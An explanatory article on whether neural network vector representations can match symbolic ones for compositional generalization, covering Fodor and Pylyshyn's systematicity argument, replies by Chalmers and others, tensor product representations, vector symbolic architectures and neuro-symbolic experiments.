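# Vector and symbolic representations in neural networks, and what they mean for compositional generalization

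## Vectors, symbols and new combinations of known parts

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language models and image generators, hold information as lists of numbers called vectors. Logic, grammar and computer programs use discrete symbols, such as words, variables and operators, which keep their identity wherever they occur and can be rearranged by rules. Since the 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether vectors can do what symbols do. Much of the disagreement concerns compositional generalization, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. People are very good at this. Most sentences in a newspaper are new to its readers, who understand them because they know the words and the grammar.

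The ability matters in practice because no dataset covers every combination. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, and found most of the table empty. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur. Each further property multiplies the number of possible combinations, so collecting more images of the same kind does not fill the gaps.

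### A grid with a missing cell

Suppose each image in a dataset shows one shape in one colour. Three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle) give nine combinations. The training set contains eight of them and leaves out the red square, which is called a held-out combination. A network that generalizes compositionally will still label a red square "red" and "square", or draw one on request. A network that has instead learned the rule "red things are circles or triangles" will fail, although that rule fits its training data perfectly. In the notation of Uselis and colleagues, C₁ is the set of colours and C₂ is the set of shapes. Training covers a subset S_train of the grid C₁ × C₂, and the test covers the remaining cells.

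Red and square must both appear elsewhere in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) counts a test as compositional only under this condition. If training contained no red at all, the model would have to guess about an unfamiliar value, which is interpolation if the value lies inside the training range and extrapolation if it lies outside.

Systematicity is a closely related idea, and *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) treats systematic and compositional generalization as largely the same thing. The terms are still worth distinguishing, because compositional generalization is something a network does on a test, while systematicity is a property of the system: if it can handle some combinations of parts, it can also handle structurally related ones. For example, a system that understands "cats chase dogs" also understands "dogs chase cats".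 *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an old example from the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows the difference. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart on those 100 sentences. But if a new name, z, is introduced in a single sentence, Fz, the speaker with the rule will also understand Gz and Hz, and the memorizer will not.

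Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above suggest. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that "combinatorial generalization", a term often used to mean compositional generalization, has no agreed definition. The paper distinguishes recombining an object's features from recombining whole objects. The red square is an example of the first. Sentences are more like scenes with several objects, because it matters who does what to whom as well as who is present. A network that succeeds with coloured shapes may therefore not succeed with sentences.

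### Vectors, encoders and probes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for its examples. For a given input, each unit in a layer has a level of activity, and the list of these levels is the layer's vector. The vector can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. As Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neurocompositional computing*, "lock" and "fasten" occur in similar contexts, so a network gives them nearby vectors, and what it learns about one word extends to the other.

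Many of the experiments use networks in which an encoder turns the input into a vector and a decoder turns that vector into an output. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten copies of such a network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. All ten reached 100% accuracy on lists outside the training set. The decoder receives only the encoder's vector, so that vector has to contain both the letters and their positions. With images, the task is usually to reproduce the input from a small internal code called the latent. A common design, the variational autoencoder, adds a training penalty that pulls the latent towards a standard bell-curve distribution, which also encourages its numbers to vary independently.

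To find out what a vector contains, researchers train a probe, a simple model that tries to predict one factor, such as colour or the subject of a sentence, from the vector. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that an accurate probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. Nor does it show that training organized the information. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated data from two hidden numbers and passed them through networks of various widths. From about 100 units upwards, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, even from an untrained network with random weights. Trained and random networks differed only when the researchers instead predicted the network's whole vector from the two numbers. The numbers accounted for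 about a fifth of the variation in the vector in the random networks, but over 99% in a trained network of 1,024 units, provided that training penalized large weights. A probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how a network arranges the information it encodes.

In a disentangled representation, separate parts of the vector encode separate factors. The standard example, used in the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), is Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes that vary in six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. In a disentangled code, changing the object's shape alters the part for shape and leaves the other five unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether such a code is enough for compositional generalization. It might be, because representing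 a red square requires only the "red" setting of one part and the "square" setting of another.

### Three contrasts

"Vectors versus symbols" covers at least three contrasts, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted as if it settled another.

Representations can differ in how many numbers they use for each concept. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls a representation scalar-based if each factor has a single number and vector-based if each factor has several numbers of its own. Both kinds can be disentangled under the definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which requires only that each factor have an independent subspace of the vector, of any size. Colour, for example, might take one number for hue or three for the amounts of red, green and blue. In *Compositional Generalization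 via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built both kinds by hand for a network that draws a bright spot at a position (x, y). In one version, a single unit represented x and another represented y, each growing more active as its coordinate increased. In the other, each coordinate had a row of units with a bump of activity at the place matching its value, a simple population code like those found in the brain. No unit in either version carried information about both coordinates.

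A different contrast is whether the vector has internal structure that marks which element goes where. The simplest way to code a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. McCoy and colleagues give a miniature case: if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. This works until order matters. Addition gives the same result in any order, so

e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) = e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats),

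and "cats chase dogs" gets exactly the same code as "dogs chase cats". No decoder, however large, can recover from that code who chased whom. The same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or for "if P then Q" and "if Q then P".

Disentanglement does not solve the binding problem, which is the problem of representing which features belong to which object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a code with separate parts for colour and for kind of fruit. When a red apple and a green pear appear together, the code represents red, green, apple and pear, but it would represent the same four features for a green apple and a red pear. Greff and colleagues regard the lack of a flexible binding mechanism as the underlying reason why networks generalize less well than people.

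A network can represent elements (fillers) and positions (roles) with separate vectors and combine them by a general operation, of which the tensor product is the best-known example. With 10,000 words and three positions, this takes 10,003 vectors. Giving every pairing its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, would take 30,000 unrelated vectors. A network that had only seen "cats" as a subject would then have learned nothing it could use when "cats" appeared as an object, and compositional generalization is about handling such new combinations.

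The remaining contrast is between continuous and discrete codes. The numbers in a vector can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas Smolensky and colleagues describe a symbol as all-or-none, meaning that it either is an A or it isn't. They think a symbolic system can easily combine "lock" and "-able" into "lockable" but has no natural way to get from "lock" to "fasten", while an ordinary network is good at the second task and bad at the first. Networks can also learn discrete codes. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, compared autoencoders with continuous latents to a pair of networks that communicate in messages of up to ten symbols. The sender describes an image using a fixed vocabulary of symbols, which acquire their meanings only during training, and the receiver redraws the image from the message.

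Those messages show that the contrasts can combine in different ways. They consist of discrete symbols in a definite order, yet the receiver turns each symbol into a vector of many numbers before using it. A single number for hue and a code built from tensor products are both continuous, but the number has no internal structure and the code has a lot. So an experiment in which several numbers per concept work better than one is not alone evidence about structure, and still less evidence that symbols are unnecessary.

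### Random and regional hold-outs

Results also depend on how the experimenter chooses the held-out combinations, and quite different tests are all called compositional. An ordinary machine-learning test draws training and test items at random from one pool. A compositional test uses combinations that don't appear in training. The experimenter can scatter these across the grid of possible combinations or hold out a whole region of it.

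Xu and colleagues split the combinations between training and test sets at random. One of their datasets, dSprites, contains simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, with 3, 6, 10, 32 and 32 values respectively. That makes roughly 184,000 combinations, with one image for each. A tenth of the images went into training, the same proportion that Yang and colleagues used. Every test image is a new combination, but it has 78 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one property (2 + 5 + 9 + 31 + 31). On average, the training set contains about eight of these neighbours, and the chance that it contains none of them is about 3 in 10,000. A network can therefore do fairly well on such a test by staying close to its training examples.

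In Liang and colleagues' training images, spots appeared everywhere except in a square block in the middle. Every value of x and every value of y occurred in training, but the pairs inside the block did not. For a spot near the centre, the closest training images lie some distance away, at the edge of the block. With coloured shapes, a scattered hold-out might remove red squares but leave orange squares and red rectangles, while a regional hold-out like this one would remove all the reddish four-sided shapes.

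In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) describe a split between training and test data by a number c, the fewest factor values that a test item may share with its closest training item. With I factors, c = I is an ordinary test, c from 1 to I − 1 tests compositional generalization, and c = 0 tests extrapolation. They trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Nearly every model was perfect at c = I, and none generalized properly at c = 0. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c.

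A plausible reason for the slope is that the network may store "small cube" as a single item. Such a network can still pass on a small blue cube if training included small cubes in other colours, but it fails when the split removes all small cubes from training. Only the latter split tests whether the network separates size from shape. Earlier studies chose different values of c, often without comment, so their scores are hard to compare.

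Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, define concept distance as the number of attributes in which two combinations differ. They trained image generators on shapes that varied in form, colour and size, with two options for each. One training set contained a large red circle and the three variants that differ from it in one attribute. The generators learned to draw combinations at distance 1 from the training set before those at distance 2, such as a small blue triangle.

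Tests on sequences can also withhold combinations systematically. Smolensky and colleagues trained networks to copy five-digit sequences but left out every sequence with a 1 in position 1, a 2 in position 2, or any other digit that matched its position. The networks had seen every digit and every position in training, but not these five pairings. The language benchmarks SCAN and COGS similarly withhold chosen words and constructions.

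### The main positions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that systematicity requires representations with real constituents, and that a network can have it only by implementing a symbol system. Supporters of hybrid systems prefer to join a network to a separate symbolic program and use each for what it does well. Smolensky and colleagues hold that vectors can carry symbolic structure themselves if the network is designed for it. McCoy and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary networks develop such structure through training alone. Yang and colleagues argue that the key is to represent each concept with a vector rather than a single number. Liang and colleagues reply that with either format, separate codes for separate factors are not enough unless the network also keeps the factors separate through to its output. Uselis and colleagues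 emphasize the training data, and the variety of its combinations more than its size. Russin and colleagues argue that networks can acquire compositional behaviour without built-in symbols, by learning how to learn across many tasks.

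## The argument that systematic generalization needs symbols

In the mid-1980s many psychologists and philosophers took up neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked this approach and defended what they called the classical view, that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much like the workings of a digital computer. They accepted that the brain is a network of neurons but denied that a theory of thought should be stated in terms of units and connection strengths.

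They define a classical system by two conditions. Its complex representations have constituents, so whatever represents "A and B" literally contains something that represents A. Its operations also depend on that structure, so a single rule can take anything of the form P&Q and yield P.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two toy machines that both infer A from A&B. The classical machine writes formulas on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form P&Q, it writes P. The network has a node labeled "A&B" and another labeled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. But the node for A&B has no part that means A, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it made no difference whether a node was one unit or a pattern across many, since a pattern can also lack parts that mean anything.

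### The argument, premise by premise

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A classical architecture explains this, because both thoughts consist of the same constituents and the same rules put them together.
3. Association between nodes does not explain it, because a network can have a node for one of these thoughts and none for the other.
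4. A network can have constituents and structure-sensitive operations, but it then implements a classical system.

A network theory of the mind therefore either fails to explain systematicity or describes how a neural network implements a symbol system. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism is an inadequate theory of cognitive architecture in the first case and not an alternative to the classical theory in the second.

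Earlier arguments for mental symbols started from productivity, people's apparent ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity assumes only that native speakers who know how to say one thing also know how to say its close relatives, whereas a tourist with a phrase book may not. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. They argued that if animal minds were unsystematic, many animals could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. The body of their paper cites no empirical studies for this premise, as van Gelder and Niklasson (1994) complained in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*.

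The second premise draws on grammar. Suppose a grammar has two noun phrases, "John" and "the girl", one transitive verb, "loves", and a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Anyone who has mastered this grammar can form all four of its sentences, including "the girl loves the girl". The words must also keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to the next. The inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. On the classical view, thoughts are systematic in the same way because mental symbols recur with the same meaning in different arrangements.

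In the toy network, by contrast, a node for P&Q&R and a node for P&Q resemble each other only in their labels. A designer could wire the network to infer P from both, from one of them, or only from premises with an odd number of parts, and each version would be an equally good connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a repair in which each unit stands for an element in a role, so "John loves Mary" activates John-subject, loves and Mary-object. This distinguishes it from "Mary loves John", but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need about as many as there are sentences in the language. Systematicity would also remain unexplained, because John-subject and John-object would be as unrelated as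 the separate vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object.

### A guarantee, not a demonstration

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. Someone could decide, for example, to build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Those networks would be systematic because of the builder's policy, and other networks with the same architecture could still have one node without the other. To explain why all minds are systematic, they wrote, a theory needs "a mechanism that is able to enforce the stipulation", and the only one they knew of was classical architecture.

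A trained network that gets every held-out combination right shows that networks can be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that, so the result does not refute them. To answer their argument, someone would have to explain why such networks are systematic, whether because of their design or because of how they learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not expect learning to help. They described it as a way of modelling the statistics of experience, which would not by itself lead a network to fill in combinations missing from its experience.

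Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to treating networks as implementations of symbol systems. But they thought psychologists would learn little from a theory of the implementation, since biophysics and quantum mechanics also describe processes that implement thought.

### Two replies from 1990

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had been trying to put structured representations into networks for years. One of their examples is a 1981 network by Geoffrey Hinton that stored facts as links between concepts. Chater and Oaksford agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Neurons are slow, so a mental act that takes less than a second has time for only about 100 sequential steps, or perhaps a few thousand on a generous estimate. Adding 1,000,000 and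 1,000,000 by moving 1 at a time from the second number to the first is a correct symbolic procedure, but it takes a million steps, which is too many for a sum that most people can do in under a second.

Another advantage they claimed for networks is that what a network learns about one item carries over to similar ones, as with "lock" and "fasten". For Chater and Oaksford, the real dispute is whether one can specify how people think without mentioning the hardware. This is a good answer to the charge that implementation doesn't matter. It is a much weaker reply to the first three premises, because neither speed nor similarity explains why people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

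Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, argued that their argument must contain a mistake because it would rule out compositional representations in every neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with a localist network, which has one node for each concept, and then assert that spreading each concept over many nodes changes nothing. Since every network is either localist or distributed, their conclusion would apply even to networks that implement classical systems, which Fodor and Pylyshyn agree do have compositional representations.

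Chalmers also put the point in terms of sets. Let C be all networks, L the localist ones, IMP the ones that implement classical systems, and FP the ones without compositional representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that FP = C − IMP. What they have established, he argued, is only

L ⊆ FP ⊆ C − IMP,

and this leaves open how many distributed networks fall on each side.

In a longer version, *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers considered the defence that the argument may assume from the start that compositional representations require classical constituents, which would exempt implementations. He replied that this assumption is what is in dispute. He also explained why distributed codes might do better. In a localist network the code for John stays in one place, but in a distributed network it can change with John's position in the sentence. Chalmers trained networks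 to work on such codes directly, for example to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive without first extracting the words, although Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had argued that structure-sensitive operations need explicit copies of the parts.

But he conceded that movable codes allow compositional representations without guaranteeing them. His objection is therefore strong against a proof that networks can't have such representations, but much weaker against the demand for an explanation. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument can be defended against Chalmers but has a different flaw.

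### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

The same standard applies to classical systems. A symbol system could build every sentence from a subject phrase, "loves" and an object phrase, with "John" as its only subject phrase and "the girl" as its only object phrase. This system has constituents, and its operations depend on structure, so it meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions. Yet it can produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

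The grammar in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example avoids this gap by putting "John" and "the girl" in the same category, but neither condition requires that. They simply assume that the rule for combining noun phrases and verbs is a fact about English. In a footnote, they cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases as structurally different. If so, children learn systematic grammars, but a classical architecture alone does not explain why.

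Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to allow for gaps, whereas one would expect gaps in a network. This is plausible in the example, since the unsystematic grammar needs an extra category. But it makes systematicity the default for symbol systems, which is weaker than a guarantee. If a default is enough to explain systematicity in symbol systems, it should be enough in networks too. A learning process that usually leads a network to reuse the same code for "John" in both positions would then count as an explanation.

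Van Gelder and Niklasson questioned the second premise in another way, by asking whether people have the kind of systematicity that a classical architecture implies. They drew on a 1983 study in which Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw asked psychologists, biologists and physicists to judge simple inferences. One was modus tollens: if P then Q, and not Q, so not P. Some of the scientists saw it in letters and others in sentences about a terrier called Rex. Only 41% of those who saw letters recognized it as valid, compared with 69% of those who saw sentences. Both versions have the same form, so a mind that reasons by form alone should do equally well on both. Van Gelder and Niklasson concluded that human abilities come in clusters, but not the ones a classical architecture predicts.

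A defender could answer that people have the underlying competence and that limits on memory or attention cause the errors. Van Gelder and Niklasson replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had chosen to argue from systematicity to avoid relying on ideal competence, and that nobody had a plausible account of how such limits would produce these particular errors. Still, failing to see that an inference is valid is quite different from being unable to think that the girl loves John, and Van Gelder and Niklasson offer no evidence that people have gaps of the second kind.

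A quarter of a century after the original paper, *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, by O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, took a middle position. It argued that people are less systematic than the classical view implies. For example, people effortlessly read "flies" and "like" differently in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". Yet people can also learn logic and algebra, and judge the grammar of nonsense sentences, which the networks of the 1980s could not explain. The paper proposed that the brain combines systems that depend heavily on context with others, especially in the prefrontal cortex, that treat the parts of an input more independently. If this is right, a theory that guaranteed full systematicity would predict more systematicity than people show.

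### Rules that hold for every value

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the argument a more testable form. In *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the mind has variables and rules that hold for every value a variable can take. "The output is the same as the input" is one such rule. Someone who understands it can apply it to any input, including one unlike the examples they learned it from.

In Gary Marcus's best-known illustration, a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every training example is even, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111 as a test, people who have seen the same examples tend to answer 1111, while a standard network answers 1110.

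The reason lies in how such networks learn. Each output unit has its own set of weights, so what the first three units learn about copying a 1 does not help the fourth. The correct answer for the fourth unit is 0 in every training example, and it learns to give 0 regardless of the input. The connection from the fourth input unit to the fourth output unit could have corrected this, but training changes a weight in proportion to

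(activity of the input unit) × (error of the output unit),

and the activity of the fourth input unit was always zero. That weight therefore stays at its random starting value. The network has seen the digit 1 and it has seen the fourth position, but never the two together, as in the copying test with digits that never appeared in their matching positions.

The result depends on the network's design. If every position used the same weights, a network that learned to copy a 1 in the first position would also copy a 1 in the fourth. Marcus can reply that the designer has then built in a rule that holds for every position. He objects to networks that do without variables, but does not deny that a network could implement them.

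### Neuro-symbolic systems

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, so they should show the benefits that Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus expected from symbols. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) agree with them that compositional generalization is still "a foundational weakness of modern neural networks". But they question whether grounding, which means correctly connecting a system's symbols to what it perceives, is enough for the system to combine those symbols in new ways. They find that much of this work, including Marcus's book, assumes it is.

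They tested it on images of logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where no digit may repeat in a row, column or block. Their system turns each image into a table giving the probability of each digit in each cell, and checks the table against rules written in logic. The rules use degrees of truth from 0 to 1, because a network can only learn from quantities that change gradually. If A is true to degree a and B to degree b, "A and B" is true to degree max(0, a + b − 1), so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The system adjusts the table to fit the rules better, settles provisionally on some digits, and repeats this for as many steps as the puzzle needs. A comparison system, which Shahid and Rothe call grounding-only, goes from the image to a finished solution in one step. Both systems recognized about 95% of the digits they had trained on.

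| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Step-by-step system | One-step system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 31 of 50 solved | 4 of 50 solved |
| Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic rules | 52% | 22% |
| Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles | 36% | 4% |

Shahid and Rothe report overall scores of 51.2% and 11.3%, although the three results for the step-by-step system average 50%. They conclude that a system needs both grounding and explicit training in reasoning.

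The gap is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate grounding very well. The "grounding-only" system trained on complete puzzle solutions, so its training encouraged learning to combine digits as much as the other system's did, but it couldn't work in several steps. Only the last row of the table tests new combinations of known parts. The first row uses new digits, and the second uses new arithmetic rules, which the researchers added to the step-by-step system by hand at test time.

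In the first row of results, neither system could name the digits 5 to 9, but the step-by-step system gave them clearly different internal codes, so it could apply the rule that no two cells in a row may match. That looks a lot like one of Marcus's rules, since it works for values that never appeared in training, but the system applies it by comparing vectors, without having to identify the symbols.

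Shahid and Rothe also trained a version that received the correct symbols directly and only had to learn the reasoning. It did worse than the full system at satisfying the puzzle's constraints, scoring 0.45 against 0.76, even though on the classical view it might seem to have the easiest job. They suspect that learning from uncertain images made the full system's reasoning more robust, but they did not test this.

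Even a system that follows its rules perfectly may attach the wrong meanings to its symbols. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a network that sees three images of digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. In another example, a driving system has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and it learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. This causes no trouble until someone reuses the system in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but still has to stop for pedestrians.

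The paper by Marra and colleagues grew out of a workshop in October 2026 and is not a full survey of the field. It hypothesizes that explicit rules and reusable parts help with new combinations, and cites some encouraging results. Systems called Neural Logic Machines learned sorting and graph problems from small examples and then solved larger ones. Another system, which trained a network and its symbolic component together, generalized better than purely neural systems from adding short numbers to adding long ones, and from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with fewer disks to puzzles with more. In all of these tests the new problems were larger versions of the old ones, so they provide little evidence about what happens when particular pairings are missing from training.

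## How a vector can encode a symbolic structure

Neuro-symbolic systems leave the rules to a separate program. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed instead that vectors can carry symbolic structure themselves, provided the network has an operation that binds elements to positions. In his tensor product representation (TPR), every filler has a vector and so does every role. The code for a whole structure, s, is the sum of the products of its fillers and roles:

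s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A filler with n numbers and a role with m numbers give a grid of n rows and m columns, with fᵢ × rⱼ in row i and column j.

### Cats and dogs in four numbers

Take two nouns and two roles, and leave out the verb to keep the grid small:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (1, 1)

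In this table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

| Sentence | Subject ⊗ | Object ⊗ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | cats: 1, 0 / 0, 0 | dogs: 0, 0 / 1, 1 | 1, 0 / 1, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | dogs: 0, 0 / 1, 0 | cats: 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 1, 1 / 1, 0 |

These two codes differ, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give both sentences the same code. "Cats" also has the same vector in both roles, so what a network learns about that vector can apply in either role.

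To find out who is chasing, the network needs an unbinding vector for each role, which gives 1 when multiplied by its own role and 0 when multiplied by the other. For the subject this is (1, −1), because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. For the object it is (0, 1). Applying (1, −1) to each row of the code for "cats chase dogs" gives

row 1: 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1
row 2: 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0

The result is (1, 0), the vector for "cats". Applying the unbinding vector (0, 1) gives (0, 1), the vector for "dogs". The same two unbinding vectors recover "dogs" as the subject and "cats" as the object of the reversed sentence.

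The subject role cannot be its own unbinding vector, because the two roles overlap. Applying (1, 0) to the grid gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of cats and dogs. If the roles were at right angles and had length 1, each would be its own unbinding vector.

Unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Tetzlaff (2006) points out in *Bee-ing There* that Smolensky's scheme depends on this. Suppose the verb gets the role (0, 1). The object role then equals the subject role plus the verb role, so "cats" as object has the same code as "cats" as both subject and verb. No unbinding vector can separate the two, so three roles need vectors of at least three numbers. The fillers don't have to be independent, so "lock" and "fasten" can have very similar vectors and still be recovered exactly.

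A TPR can also represent states between two symbolic structures. The vector (1, 0.5) is halfway between subject and object, and a filler bound to it is half in each role. It makes little sense for a cat to be half subject and half object, but Smolensky and colleagues apply the idea to the French phrase *petit ami*, where the "t" sound belongs partly to the end of one word and partly to the start of the next. They report that linguists can use such blends to explain some sound patterns that no single theory with all-or-none positions covers.

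### Nested structures and noisy codes

A filler can itself be a structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. Tetzlaff gives Smolensky's code for a small tree meaning "Andy loves Betty":

V = r₀ ⊗ L + r₁ ⊗ (r₀ ⊗ A + r₁ ⊗ B)

L, A and B are the vectors for "loves", "Andy" and "Betty", while r₀ and r₁ stand for the left and right branches. The formula multiplies each word's vector by one role vector per level of depth, so L is multiplied by one role vector and A and B by two each. An item at depth d therefore takes n × mᵈ numbers, where n is the length of a word vector and m is the length of a role vector. With n = 100 and m = 2, that is 102,400 numbers at depth 10 and about 105 million at depth 20. Vectors of different lengths can't be added, so either each depth needs its own block of numbers or the shorter vectors need padding.

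A full binary tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, and the encoding has room for a word at each one. Hardly any sentences have more than a few dozen words, so nearly all of that room is unused.

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by keeping every code the same length. Gayler uses the name for a family of related approaches descended from Smolensky's tensor products. One is the holographic reduced representation, which Tony Plate introduced in the 1990s. Its fillers and roles are vectors of n numbers. It compresses the n × n grid of their tensor product into n numbers by adding the entries along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. For n = 3, the first of these numbers is f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁. According to Smolensky and colleagues, many vector symbolic architectures are TPRs compressed in some similar way. The compression loses information, so unbinding returns only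 an approximation of the filler.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), explain a simpler version that multiplies vectors number by number, written ⊙. To store the birthplaces of two American presidents, it forms

y = Virginia ⊙ Washington + Texas ⊙ Johnson

Dividing y by the vector for Johnson gives the vector for Texas plus a leftover, (Virginia ⊙ Washington) / Johnson, which does not resemble any vector in the system. The system can then recover Texas by picking the known vector closest to the result. This works because random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

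The amount of noise depends on the length of the vectors and the number of stored pairs. Suppose every entry is 1 or −1 at random, and the similarity score is 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones. With k pairs stored in vectors of n numbers, the scores vary randomly by about √(k/n). For 100 pairs in vectors of 10,000 numbers, that is 0.1, and a wrong state would almost never score highest. In vectors of 100 numbers, it is 1, and most answers would be wrong.

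Nesting requires another operation, because binding something to the same role twice cancels the role when all entries are 1 or −1. The usual solution is to shuffle the entries in a fixed way at each level. Piantadosi and colleagues write that with addition, multiplication and shuffling, these architectures can represent lists, trees, graphs and essentially all the other data structures that cognitive scientists work with.

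Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, see the noise as an advantage. A noisy code predicts that people will gradually lose track as sentences become more deeply nested, whereas a classical theory can explain this only through limits outside the theory, such as memory. They also calculated how many neurons some rival designs would need. In LISA, a model of reasoning by analogy, every proposition has its own group of neurons. A modest vocabulary of 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs would need 2,000 × 4,000 × 4,000 = 32 billion groups, and the whole brain has about 100 billion neurons. A "neural blackboard", which assigns words to temporary slots, would need roughly 800 million neurons just to hold a sentence. Stewart and Eliasmith are promoting an architecture of their own, and the blackboard estimate relies on a guess of 100 neurons per group, but the LISA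 figure follows almost directly from that model's design.

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that relied on multiplication to combine ideas could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. One known weakness of multiplication is that the similarity of two bindings is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles, so bindings whose fillers have nothing in common are unrelated even when they share a role. In the example above, "cats" as subject and "dogs" as subject have completely unrelated codes. A network can still recover the role by unbinding, but the similarity between codes doesn't help it treat all subjects alike.

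### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that Smolensky had not escaped Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Their objection concerns classical constituents, which Tetzlaff, who sides with them, defines as parts that must occur whenever the whole does.

A TPR need not meet this condition. The columns of the grid for "cats chase dogs" are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second happens to equal the vector for "dogs", but the first mixes both nouns, and no column holds "cats". The network contains only four units, with activities 1, 0, 1 and 1. According to the objection, "cats" cannot cause anything if it is not present in the network.

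According to Tetzlaff, Smolensky replies that constituents can be mathematical components of a vector without occurring separately. The network transforms each vector as a whole. The network is still systematic, because a system that can build the code for "Andy loves Betty" by multiplying and adding has everything it needs to build "Betty loves Andy". Tetzlaff answers that the processes in such a network work on single units and connections, never on the constituents.

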